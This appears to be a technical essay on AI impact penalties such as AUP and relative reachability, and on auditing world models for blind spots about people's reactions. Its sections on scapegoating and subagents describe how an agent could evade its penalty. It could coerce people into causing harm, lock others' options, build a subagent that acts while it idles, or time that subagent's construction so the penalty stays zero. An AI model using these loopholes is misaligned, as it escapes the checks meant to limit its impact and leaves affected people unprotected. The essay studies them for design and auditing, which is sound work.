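At the step where the machine pushes the vase, the person in both simulations is still responding to the situation before the push, so he leaves the vase alone. At the next step, the vase has already moved in both simulations, and he breaks it in both. The break therefore adds no penalty at either step. If a programmer let the person in the longer simulation respond to the push immediately, the break would appear in only one of the two, and the machine would be penalized for it. The two versions differ by one index in the code, so an auditor should check which one was used.

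The iterative rule takes fairly little compute, because the number of simulations grows with the number of steps in the plan, not with the number of people the person in the game represents.

### Clinginess against scapegoating

The iterative rule removes the machine's reason to restrain people, but Turner points out that it assumes people can't be corrupted. The machine can threaten the person until he breaks the vase, or coerce him more directly. In the simulations this looks the same as the innocent case, because in both the machine acts, the person responds, and the response cancels out. Turner therefore places impact penalties on a continuum, from penalizing the machine for every side effect, which rewards it for depriving others of their autonomy, to penalizing it only for its own, which rewards it for making others cause harm on its behalf.

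The scheduling agent can go wrong in both ways. Suppose it could also change the project settings so that nobody can hand over a role. Under the naive counterfactual, leaving the meeting alone scores 0, which is better than simply moving it. Moving the meeting and locking the roles scores 0.1, because the colleague can no longer leave, so the agent does both. Under the iterative rule, the agent gains nothing from the lock and simply moves the meeting. But if the colleague's departure would help with a later task, the agent could also pester her until she left, without being penalized.

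A commenter on Turner's post doubted that penalizing an agent for others' reactions must lead to this kind of control, since stopping people from acting is itself a large effect. This objection holds only if the penalty counts that control as an effect. The penalty for the lock must exceed 0.1 to deter the scheduling agent. Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset what it had done.

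He also found a difficulty with the naive baseline that gets worse as the model of people gets better. People who switch on an AI system and see it do nothing will probably conclude that the design doesn't work, and try another one. An accurate forecast of inaction therefore contains a different AI system, whose behaviour may be anything. (The stepwise baseline mostly avoids this, because it only asks what would follow if the agent paused now.)

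Turner wanted a way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who breaks it for his own reasons, without having to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. He became less optimistic that a concise one exists. He suspected that a better rule might use some equivalent of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the players according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. In the vase example, the break needs both the push and the blow, so each party is charged half. The scheduling agent's penalty would be 0.09 instead of 0.18, and it would move the meeting, by a margin of 0.01. This is a compromise between the two ends of the continuum, but it doesn't make the distinction Turner wanted, because the person at gunpoint is also charged half.

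### What changes without a perfect model

Turner's results rest on strong assumptions:

- Every party is a player that makes a choice on each turn.
- The machine can identify all the relevant players.
- It can reason sensibly about what any of them would have done.
- It predicts the other players and the consequences of every action perfectly.
- Side effects are separate events that it can list and match.

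He drops the last assumption later in the post but keeps the assumption of perfect predictions. Without perfect predictions, the machine is penalized only for the differences that its own model predicts between two simulations, and the rules have different effects.

If a blind spot keeps an agent from foreseeing the colleague's departure, the naive counterfactual doesn't penalize the agent for the departure, and neither does the iterative rule. The agent also has no reason to lock the roles, since it doesn't know there is anything to prevent. So a weak model can make an agent look free of clinginess, and the problem may then appear when somebody improves the model.

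Errors about the baseline can also let the agent avoid penalties for its own acts. If the model wrongly predicts that the person would have broken the vase anyway, the vase is broken in both simulations, and the agent can break it without penalty. The iterative rule also penalizes the agent only when simulated and actual effects match exactly, so if the model got the timing of an effect wrong by one step, the agent would not be penalized for it.

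Turner suggested that a machine without perfect knowledge could divide the probability of a side effect if it acts by the probability if it doesn't. This ratio accounts for uncertainty but doesn't correct for a poor model. For the contractor's stripped machine, the true ratio is 15, but the average model gives 2.5, so a penalty that starts at a ratio of 5 would never apply.

### Whether AUP avoids the question

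Turner later concluded that he had run into the trade-off because he was counting effects on the world. AUP instead measures how much the agent's ability to pursue various goals changes. On this view, scapegoating is possible only if the penalty assigns credit to particular parties, which AUP does not do. In *World State Is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner argues that side effects can be defined only relative to a goal and a way of dividing the world into discrete effects, and that measuring impact this way misses the point. When a reader of one of Armstrong's posts asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, Turner answered that responsibility is a red herring in impact measurement.

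He is right about ordinary scapegoating. If an agent gets a person to break a vase, the agent can no longer attain any auxiliary goal that needs the vase, so AUP penalizes it no matter who broke the vase. AUP thus penalizes the agent in full for other people's reactions, to the extent that the model predicts them and they affect an auxiliary goal.

This less clearly solves clinginess. In Turner's grid-world tests, the AUP agent leaves the sushi for the hungry person, but his eating it is part of the stepwise baseline, so the agent is not penalized for it. The colleague's departure is a reaction to the agent, and the figures for the lock above are AUP penalties. Turner uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a proxy for people's ability to achieve theirs. This proxy fails for the lock, which AUP treats as harmless because the agent can still achieve all ten auxiliary goals, even though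 the lock takes an option away from the colleague.

### The subagent argument

An agent can also build the other party itself. Armstrong (2020), in *Appendix: How a Subagent Could Get Powerful*, describes a robot that has to get a robot onto a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Teleporters in alcoves along the corridor would make the robot very powerful. To discourage it from using them, the designer adds one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot's ability to achieve this goal depends on how close it is to a teleporter. It starts two moves from one, and under a heavy penalty it zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest.

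So far AUP works as intended. Now suppose the robot can build a subagent from nearby parts. Building it doesn't change the robot's own distance from a teleporter, so AUP doesn't penalize the construction. The robot then does nothing for the rest of the episode, while the subagent walks into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The robot prefers this plan whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

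Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the reason is simple. If the agent has just done nothing, the baseline is the actual state, and the difference is zero:

$$a_{t-1} = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; b = s_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(s_t, b) = 0$$

Once the robot has built a subagent, the subagent can take any action without adding to the robot's measured impact, as long as the robot stays free to do nothing. Armstrong (2020) notes in *Stepwise Inaction and Non-Indexical Impact Measures* that this holds for every deviation measure. If the world is partly random, the measured difference may not be exactly zero, but what remains includes that randomness.

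Rollouts help somewhat. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a rollout after the construction step would include whatever the subagent goes on to do, so the agent would be penalized for it at that step. This works only if the auxiliary goals count no matter which robot achieves them, and the subagent would in fact achieve them. Armstrong answered that such rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an ordinary inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. The subagent then can't press the red button, but it can still acquire the power to teleport. The penalty now limits only what the subagent actually does, which is much weaker than limiting what the agent is able to do. The agent also still has reason to build the subagent if doing so incurs a smaller penalty than other ways of doing the task for the same reward.

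In *Subagents and Impact Measures, Full and Fully Illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) judges three penalties. One is what he calls the twenty-billion-questions measure, the penalty from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* on a huge list of chosen variables.

| Impact penalty | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does this neutralise the penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
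|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no |
| AUP | probably | yes | mostly |

The differences in the last column come from whose abilities each penalty measures. The twenty billion questions are about the world, so it makes no difference who changes it. The other two penalties are about what this particular agent could do. For a given goal, let $P_A$ be the most that the agent could gain over the baseline if it tried, and $P_{AS}$ the most that the agent and its subagent could gain if both tried. Two can always do at least as much as one:

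$$P_{AS} \ge P_A$$

Relative reachability penalises only losses of ability. If the agent has lost little, the agent and its subagent together have lost no more, so the penalty still works as intended. AUP also penalises gains, and the inequality does not limit the pair's gains, so $P_A$ can stay at zero while $P_{AS}$ becomes very large. Armstrong concludes that a subagent mostly defeats AUP's attempt to limit power.

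The designer can't simply add the subagent's abilities to the formula, because that requires a general definition of a subagent. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder that the agent could set rolling along the corridor towards the blue button, past the red one. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the red button makes no sense, but a subagent with a fixed program can't turn either. The agent can also do without a second system. If it can disable its own ability to turn, it may walk close to the red button without ever being able to reach it. In general, the penalty is weak because it depends on what the agent could do later, which the agent can restrict.

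The same applies to people. If an agent hires someone, tells him the goal and makes sure it can never give him another instruction, the agent has gained no ability of its own, whatever he then achieves.

### Turner's reply and its limits

Turner proposed to drop the auxiliary goals and penalise gains in the agent's ability at its own goal. An agent builds a powerful subagent because this gets it more of its task reward $R$, so a penalty on that very ability should register the gain. His penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

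$$\lambda \cdot \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[V_R(s') \mid s, a] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s') \mid s, \varnothing]\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s, \varnothing)}$$

$V_R$ is the most task reward the agent could still collect from a state. The numerator is how much more reward it could collect later by acting now than by waiting one step, excluding immediate reward. $Q_R(s, \varnothing)$ is the reward the agent can expect if it waits one step and then does its best, so the denominator is the reward it loses by waiting. Turner tested the change in a grid world with an off-switch. The agent disabled the switch for any $\lambda$ up to 1 with an auxiliary goal, but only for $\lambda$ up to 0.125 with the new penalty.

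An agent can still avoid the penalty by building a subagent. The penalty is zero whenever the agent does nothing, so it could only be penalized during construction, and Armstrong showed how to avoid that too. Suppose the subagent takes $N$ turns to build. The agent programs it so that, if it is ready on time, it holds the agent back for one turn and then starts the task. If it is ready one turn late, it starts immediately. The agent therefore neither gains nor loses by continuing to build instead of pausing for a turn, so the numerator of the penalty is zero at every step.

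Turner basically agreed that an agent can undermine AUP if it can add arbitrary restrictions to its own future actions. He didn't think this defeated the approach, because earlier objections had turned out to concern design choices that could be fixed. This problem had remained after all his other improvements, which he accepted as some evidence, though not strong evidence, that it is harder to solve.

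### Telling a loophole from a blind spot

Scapegoating and subagents can lower an agent's penalty even when its world model predicts accurately. Turner assumes perfect prediction throughout, and Armstrong's robot knows exactly what its subagent will do because it wrote the program. With a blind spot, the rule would penalize the agent for the reaction, but the model doesn't forecast it. An auditor who finds a suspiciously low penalty needs to know which of these is the cause, because improving the world model will fix a blind spot but not a loophole in the rule.

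Recomputing the penalty with the other agent's true policy in place of the forecast $q$ can show whether the problem lies in the world model or in the rule for charging effects to the agent. The true policy replaces $q$ in the baseline, the rollout and the values of the auxiliary goals. Everything else stays the same, including the definition of the baseline, the deviation measure and $\lambda$. If the penalty rises, the model had a blind spot. If it stays low although the other agent is doing real damage, the rule is at fault.

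It is worth doing this under two rules, the one in use and one that charges for everything. For the scheduling agent with its calendar model, the penalties for moving the meeting are:

| Charging rule | With the model's forecast | With the colleague's true behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for all reactions | 0 | 0.18 |
| Exempts other people's decisions | 0 | 0 |

The exemption hides the model's blind spot in the lower row, so an auditor who looked only there would find no difference and might conclude that the model is fine. The upper row reveals the blind spot, and the right-hand column shows how much the agent gains from the exemption.

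For a subagent, the rule that charges for everything must measure either the world, as the twenty billion questions do, or the joint abilities of agent and subagent. Here an auditor has an advantage over the designer of a formula, who must specify in advance how to identify every possible subagent. The auditor can pick out one system in the log and ask what it and the agent could do together.

If the other party is an AI system, the auditor can often use its true policy by running the same version on the same messages. For a person, the auditor has to estimate the policy from observed behaviour, and the accuracy of that estimate limits the accuracy of the result.

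### Blame relative to beliefs

There is also a formal account of when somebody is to blame for an outcome, which takes into account what they believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from an agent's epistemic state, which consists of the causal models it considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for each outcome. For an outcome $\varphi$, an action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, they define

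$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a) - \Pr(\varphi \text{ if } a')\big)$$

This is how much more likely the agent thought the outcome was if it did $a$. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have been costly. Nobody much blames Bob for failing to save Tom if the only way was to give up his own life. With $c$ for the cost of an action and $N$ for a number larger than any of the costs, the degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

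$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

and the overall degree is the highest value over all alternatives. A large $N$ means that costs hardly excuse anything.

Suppose the scheduling agent would have needed extra work, at a cost of 0.1, to find a room at the old time, and let $N = 1$. With an accurate forecast, its degree of blame for the colleague's departure is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. With the calendar model, it is 0. So if a charge based on blame uses the agent's own beliefs, it has the same blind spots as an impact penalty.

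Blame also differs from an impact penalty in that it compares the action with every alternative, which would fix the case of the car on the winding road. Doing nothing spills the coffee too, but careful driving does not, so the careless driver is to blame for the spill. The drawback is how this comparison treats outcomes that aren't bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that Bob could have shot Tom, so by their definition he has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the fact that Tom is alive. In the same way, an agent that leaves the sushi on the belt would be fully to blame for the person eating it, which brings clinginess back. For praise, they compare the action only with a default, typically doing nothing. An impact penalty has to do something similar because it has no list of bad outcomes.

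Their definition of intention bears on Turner's question about the gunpoint. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, at a table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it couldn't affect Sibella, so he intends only Rufus's death. Similarly, a machine that threatens a person to get a vase broken would not make the threat if the vase were going to break anyway, so it intends the break. The definition therefore distinguishes a scapegoating agent from one whose action merely has consequences, without requiring a theory of which kinds of influence are acceptable.

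But a penalty that counted only intended reactions would be useless for its original purpose of catching side effects, which are nearly always unintended. The scheduling agent, for example, would move the meeting even if the colleague were leaving anyway, so it doesn't intend her departure. A better use of the test is to limit an exemption. A designer could exempt other people's decisions from the penalty unless the agent intended them.

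Blame is also hard to assign when a group causes harm together. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a fish stock collapses because every fisherman overfishes. Each justifiably expects the others to overfish, so his own restraint would probably have changed nothing, and his degree of blame is low. It can be well below an equal share, even though the group's degree of blame is close to 1. The same would happen if a company ran fifty copies of a scheduling agent and each copy took the behavior of the other forty-nine as given. The company could instead treat all the copies as one agent when it computes the penalty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide a group's blame among its members, though they expect earlier work on degrees of responsibility to help. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains degrees of responsibility with an election in which somebody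 who voted for the winner is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. The degree of blame is then the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed.

### What the agent foresaw or what it should have foreseen

All these definitions need a probability distribution, and the agent's own is not always the right one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two cases in which they would not use the person's own probabilities. In the first, a driver who has had several bottles of beer believes that he is unlikely to cause an accident, and runs over a pedestrian. In the second, a doctor honestly believes that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the literature that warned of its effects on patients with a certain heart condition, and such a patient dies. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had if he had read the literature. Chockler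 and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, suggest that what the doctor should have believed may matter more than what he did believe. The definitions work with any distribution, so they don't settle which one to choose.

Designers usually compute an impact penalty from the effects the agent foresaw. They could instead wait and penalize the agent for whatever actually happened. This needs no forecast, but it penalizes the agent for bad luck, including the effects that Naiff and Goel wanted to leave out because nobody could have predicted them. The penalty also comes too late to prevent the damage, although it can still shape the agent's behaviour in training.

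Charging for what the agent should have foreseen lies in between, and requires a standard. A reasonable standard is what a good model would forecast from all the information the agent could easily have obtained. If the colleague's calendar, which the agent can read, has a daily entry for the school run, the agent should have foreseen her departure, and the charge is the full 0.18. Suppose instead that she has never told anyone about the school run, and that one colleague in twenty leaves a project after a change like this. The charge is then $3 \times 0.05 / 10 = 0.015$, even if she does leave, and the agent is right to move the meeting for a gain of 0.1.

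The agent can't apply this standard by itself. If its model already gave the forecast it should give, the two charges would be equal. The better forecast has to come from another source, such as a larger model, records of how people reacted to earlier changes, or an auditor who has read the calendar. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions using probabilistic models learned from data. A learned model could also supply the better forecast, but if it is trained on the same records as the agent's world model, it will probably overlook the same reactions.

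## Finding out why a trained model leaves out other agents' reactions

Ordinary training can produce a world model that leaves out another agent's reaction, even if the AI agent gains nothing from not knowing about it. An auditor who finds such a blind spot needs to know how it arose, because more data will fix some blind spots but not others.

### Rare reactions barely change the training loss

Designers usually train a world model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it to give the highest possible probability to the outcomes in its training data. The loss on each outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats if the logarithm is natural. Suppose the contractor strips a machine in 30% of the cases where he reads "whatever it takes", but the model puts the chance at 2%. Compared with a correct forecast, each such case costs the model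 on average

$$0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.02} + 0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.98} \approx 0.58 \text{ nats}$$

That is a large error for a single case, but if the message occurs once in 1,000 training steps, it adds only about 0.0006 nats to the average loss per step. Suppose the model also forecasts at every step whether the site's van is free, and assigns a probability of 0.52 when the true probability is 0.50. This harmless error adds 0.0008 nats per step. If the model has too little capacity to correct both errors, correcting the van forecast reduces the loss more.

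The loss also doesn't depend on how serious the consequences are. It would still be 0.58 nats if the contractor borrowed a screwdriver instead of stripping a machine.

With enough capacity and data, the loss is still lowest when the model predicts 0.30, but getting there can take a lot of data. About 100 of these messages occur in 100,000 steps, and an estimate based on 100 cases falls below 0.27 more than a fifth of the time. The maintenance agent sends the message when the estimate is below that threshold.

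A designer who suspects this cause can weight the rare cases more heavily in training and see whether the forecast moves towards 0.30. The extra weight has to go to every case with the message, whatever the contractor then did. If the designer gives ten times the weight only to cases where the contractor stripped a machine, the model will learn a probability of $3.0/(3.0 + 0.7) \approx 0.81$, and the agent will become too cautious.

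Stopping training too early can have a similar effect. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, trained models to generate video of Rocket League, a computer game in which cars play football. The models produced plausible pictures early on, and most of the remaining training went into refining how they modelled the consequences of actions. A designer who stops training once the predictions look realistic may therefore stop before the model has learned those consequences well enough for an impact penalty.

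### Models trained only to predict value

Some world models don't try to predict the next state at all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model with limited capacity should get right only what the agent will use it for. Planning uses a model to update estimates of how valuable each state is. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, the update is

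$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

where $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks, $S'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every combination of the two.

In the contractor example, suppose one model gives a 0.30 probability that a machine will be out of service after the message is sent, another gives 0.02, and both give the same probability that the part arrives on time. If the value function depends only on the part, the two models are value equivalent, and training does not favor the correct one. If we add a value function that is 10 lower when a machine is out of service, the models' updates for sending the message differ by $\gamma \times 10 \times 0.28$, which is the missing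 penalty of 2.8 multiplied by the discount factor.

Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained by maximum likelihood on three small tasks: moving through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. None of these tasks involves another agent, so ignoring other agents could not hurt the results. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents it as an advantage that such models can ignore anything unrelated to the task. Grimm and colleagues interpret several successful systems as examples of this approach, including MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games.

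Their results also suggest that a designer who uses AUP can remedy this by adding the value functions of the auxiliary goals to the set. Each added function rules out some models, and a model that is right for several functions is right for any weighted sum of them. Suppose the world has 1,000 states and the set contains the task's value function and those of ten auxiliary goals. For each action in each state, the model has 999 free probabilities, and up to 989 of them may remain undetermined. This doesn't matter for a penalty that only needs those values one step ahead. Relative reachability leaves fewer probabilities undetermined, because it has one value function for every state. If those functions are all independent, only the true model is right for all of them.

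However, the agent doesn't know the auxiliary goals' true values and has to estimate them from the same experience. If the contractor's reaction is rare in the data, those estimates will barely reflect it either. The remedy does account for the stakes, since it penalizes an error about a stripped machine more than one about a screwdriver.

An agent with only short-term goals may not need to learn about reactions. *General agents contain world models* proves that a myopic agent, which cares only about the immediate result of its action, can act optimally without its policy revealing anything useful about how the world works. In the paper's experiments, the model recovered from an agent became more accurate as the agent mastered longer goals, and its error roughly halved when the goals were four times as long. An agent that is rewarded as soon as the contractor confirms an order has little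 reason to learn what he does afterwards.

### Reactions that change after deployment

A model can fit its training data perfectly and be wrong later because people's behavior has changed. The AI agent may have caused the change. For example, the old records may show how the contractor treated orders from a human dispatcher, who would have noticed a missing machine, and the contractor may treat the agent's orders differently.

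*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a standard bound on the error in a predicted value. The bound includes one kind of mismatch, the difference between the AI agent's policy that collected the data and the agent's policy under evaluation. If the contractor changes his policy, the environment changes, so a model that was accurate becomes inaccurate.

The split of the transition function by reactions gives a limit on the damage. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If only the reaction forecast changes, from $q$ to $q'$, then

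$$\text{TV}(p, p') \le \text{TV}(q, q')$$

If the contractor's chance of stripping a machine rises from 0.10 to 0.30, a previously perfect model can therefore be off by up to 0.20 in predicting what follows the message.

Adding new data to the old corrects the model slowly. Suppose the records contain 900 replies from the dispatcher's time, with a rate of 0.10, and the agent adds each new case to them. If the rate among new cases is 0.30, the pooled rate is 0.12 after 100 new messages and reaches 0.27 only after 5,100, by which time the contractor has stripped about 1,500 machines. A model that uses only the latest 100 replies would approach the new rate much sooner, but its estimates would be noisier. An auditor can detect this cause by fitting the model separately to old and recent records.

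### How far the penalty can be wrong

Suppose the model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation for every state and action, and every auxiliary goal pays a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The highest possible value is then $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the model misplaces a probability of $\varepsilon$ at the next step, it can move that probability from the best possible future to the worst, which changes the value by at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Errors at later steps add to this. With $\Delta$ for the largest error in any value,

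$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is known as the simulation lemma. The two values that AUP compares can be wrong in opposite directions. The difference can therefore be wrong by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this limit is 19.8 on a scale of 100. Averaging over several auxiliary goals doesn't reduce it, because all of them may be wrong in the same way.

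Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard derivation overcounts. It lets the model misplace another $\varepsilon$ of probability at every step, even when that probability is already in the wrong place, until the total exceeds 100%. Their corrected bound, with $\varepsilon$ in total variation and no error in the rewards, is

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

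In the example, this gives an error bound of 9.0 per value instead of 9.9, and so 18.0 for the difference. The old and new bounds differ more for worse models. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the old bound allows an error of 198 in a value that can't exceed 100, while the new bound is 66.

Most models will do much better than either bound. A model comes close to a bound only if it makes errors of nearly the full size in state after state, always in the same direction, and each error moves probability between very good and very bad futures. The errors must also differ between the two branches that the penalty compares.

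An averaged reaction can meet these conditions. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every day that the colleague stays on the project, with a daily discount factor of 0.99. If the meeting isn't moved, she never leaves, and the goal is worth 100. If it is moved, she leaves with a probability of 0.002 each day, or about 18% over 100 days, and the goal is worth $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.998) \approx 83.5$. A model that averages the two cases gives a daily probability of 0.001 in both, so its estimate of the goal's value is 91.0 whether or not the meeting is moved. Its daily forecast is never wrong by more than 0.001, but the estimated difference between the two cases is 0 instead of 16.5.

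With a shorter horizon, at $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound falls from 19.8% of the scale to 1.8%, or 0.18 on a scale of 10. But the true difference also falls to 1.8% of the scale, so the colleague's slow departure hardly counts either. Lobel and Parr's bound is tight for a single value, meaning some pair of worlds reaches it exactly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that better analysis won't close the gap, so further progress has to come from changing what the model learns to predict.

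The bound also requires a limit on the largest error, while the error reported in training is an average. The model's error about the contractor is 0.28 and occurs in one step out of 1,000. If the model is otherwise perfect, its average error is 0.00028, well below the 0.001 in the example, but its largest error is still 0.28. With an error that large, even Lobel and Parr's bound allows a value to be wrong by about 97 out of 100. A low average error therefore guarantees almost nothing about the penalty for a rare message.

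Testing one pair of actions doesn't guarantee much about another pair either. *Dual-Frontier* constructs a task where the model correctly ranks one alternative above the current action but wrongly ranks a second above it too. The error that causes this can be arbitrarily small if the second alternative and the current action are nearly equal in value. In the contractor's case, a model may be right about the difference between a polite order and no order but wrong about the difference between a polite order and "whatever it takes".

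### What the grid-world tests assumed

Published tests of impact penalties provide little evidence about these errors. In Turner's 2018 experiments, one planning agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog, and another had to leave the sushi for a hungry person. Both had access to the simulator, so they predicted the dog and the person correctly by construction. Turner also tested agents that learned their values from experience, but those agents could compare acting with waiting over only a single step, so they are not a good test of delayed reactions.

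Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model for the baseline but let the agent learn reachability from its own experience. At the start, the agent treats every state as unreachable from every other, and it adds a route only after observing the transitions along it. Losing an option that the agent has never discovered therefore adds nothing to the penalty. Their method also assumes a deterministic world. In an office, if an annoyed colleague had once handed over her figures, the agent would treat asking her as a dependable way to get them from then on, even if she refused nine times out of ten. These simplifications were harmless in small grids with predictable inhabitants.

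Turner thought it unlikely that inaccurate models would allow high impact in practice, because an agent with a terrible model can't achieve much unless someone puts it close to the means of doing great harm. This argument is reasonable for an agent whose model is poor throughout. But the maintenance agent's model correctly predicts that orders produce parts, and the contractor supplies the means of doing harm.

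Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, tested a penalty that used no world model in a more complex environment. SafeLife is a grid world where patterns of living cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. In some levels, cells called spawners generate new yellow patterns at random. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns and should leave the others alone, including fragile green ones. The penalty charged it an amount $\lambda$ for every cell that changed from its starting state and refunded the amount if the agent changed the cell back. These are the average results for removing patterns in levels with spawners, with side effects as a share of the possible maximum:

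| $\lambda$ | Task performance | Steps per level | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agent without a penalty barely disturbed the yellow patterns. The agent with a penalty of 0.5 stayed in the level more than seven times as long and destroyed newly generated patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state. When the task was to create patterns, the yellow score with the same penalty was 0.09.

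This is clinginess towards a random process, since the first version of SafeLife has no tasks with several agents. As in the sushi experiment, the cause is the starting-state baseline. With an inaction baseline and a model that predicted the spawners, the new patterns would cancel out. The result therefore shows that failing to predict what others do anyway makes the penalty too high, but it doesn't test the failure to predict how they react, which makes the penalty too low. Wainwright and Eckersley suggest that agents could learn their own approximate simulations, which would allow tests of both failures.

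### Learned models with several agents

Work on learned world models with several agents has grown quickly, but it usually aims for better prediction or higher reward. According to Hu and colleagues, most world models represent other agents only as part of the environment. Their model receives the controls and views of all four Rocket League players. They report that such multiplayer models substantially outperform single-player ones because the additional information reduces uncertainty about what happens next. They also note that a model with several players can attribute an effect to the wrong player, ignore one player's actions or mix up the effects of several.

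This is evidence that leaving out other agents makes predictions worse, but it doesn't show that the better model could forecast a reaction. That model learns $p(s' \mid s, a, h)$, which predicts the next state given the other players' actions $h$. An impact penalty also requires $q(h \mid s, a)$, a forecast of those actions, because the agent has to choose before the others respond. All the players in the training data were bots, so a forecast of their behaviour might not hold for people.

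*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a separate component that predicts the actions of all the other agents from what one agent has observed so far. An auditor can check these predictions directly. But the component learns from a store of past experience, so if the teammates are still learning, it partly learns how they used to behave. There seems to be no published figure for how much accuracy a learned world model loses when the other agents change their policies. Hu and colleagues have released their data and code, so researchers could start measuring this by testing the model on matches between different bots.

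Predicting other agents may be the hardest part of a world model to learn. *Look Back*, a 2026 paper, studies agents that repeatedly choose an action and receive a reward that also depends on what the others do. Each agent faces several others with as much computing capacity as itself, so it can't simulate them all. The paper compares an ordinary world model, which has to predict the others' contributions to the reward, with a counterfactual model, which observes those contributions and estimates what a different action would have earned. The counterfactual model was easier to learn, even with many other agents.

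That shortcut would be dangerous in an impact penalty. Suppose the contractor has stripped a machine after reading "whatever it takes", and the agent uses its model to predict what would have happened after a polite message. If the model keeps his observed action fixed, he strips the machine in both cases, so the difference is zero. Turner's rule that holds the person's reaction fixed has the same flaw, but here it comes from how the model learns.

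A method from driving research can help show whether a model lacks information about other agents or has failed to learn from it. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) splits a model's prediction error into two parts by also computing the prediction the model would make if the other agents shared their information. The difference between the two predictions is the part due to missing information, and the remaining error has other causes. An auditor of the maintenance agent could run its model with and without the opening hours of the contractor's supplier. If the forecast of stripped machines improves with the hours included, the agent needs access to them. If the forecast hardly changes, the auditor should look at the training objective and the age of the data.

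## Testing the model's predictions of people and AI systems

The usual measures of accuracy are poor at finding the model's blind spots. A useful test varies what the agent does and measures how the reactions of people and other AI systems change.

### A test of the predicted change

For an agent that sends messages, the test has six steps:

1. List the people and AI systems that the agent can influence. These include everyone who receives its messages, everyone who reads the files or calendars it edits, and everyone to whom those people and systems pass on work.
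2. For each of them, write several versions of a message that differ only in wording. Add a version in which the agent sends nothing, because the penalty's baseline is often inaction.
3. Have the world model forecast the reaction to every version, and store the forecasts before sending anything.
4. Choose at random which version to send on each occasion, and record the reactions for as long as the penalty's rollout runs.
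5. For each recipient, work out how much the reaction changed from one version to another, and compare this with the change the model predicted.
6. Multiply each error by the size of the side effect on the penalty's scale, and add up the results.

The random choice matters because ordinary records don't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the occasion. The maintenance agent may write "whatever it takes" mostly on days when the contractor's supplier is closed. The contractor might have stripped a machine on those days even after a polite message, so the wording would seem to have more effect than it did.

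Suppose the auditor tests four recipients and sends each of them equal numbers of plain and urgent messages. In this invented example, the model's forecast for each recipient is the same for both messages:

| Side effect | Size | Rate after a plain message | Rate after an urgent message | Model's forecast for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor strips a machine | 10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
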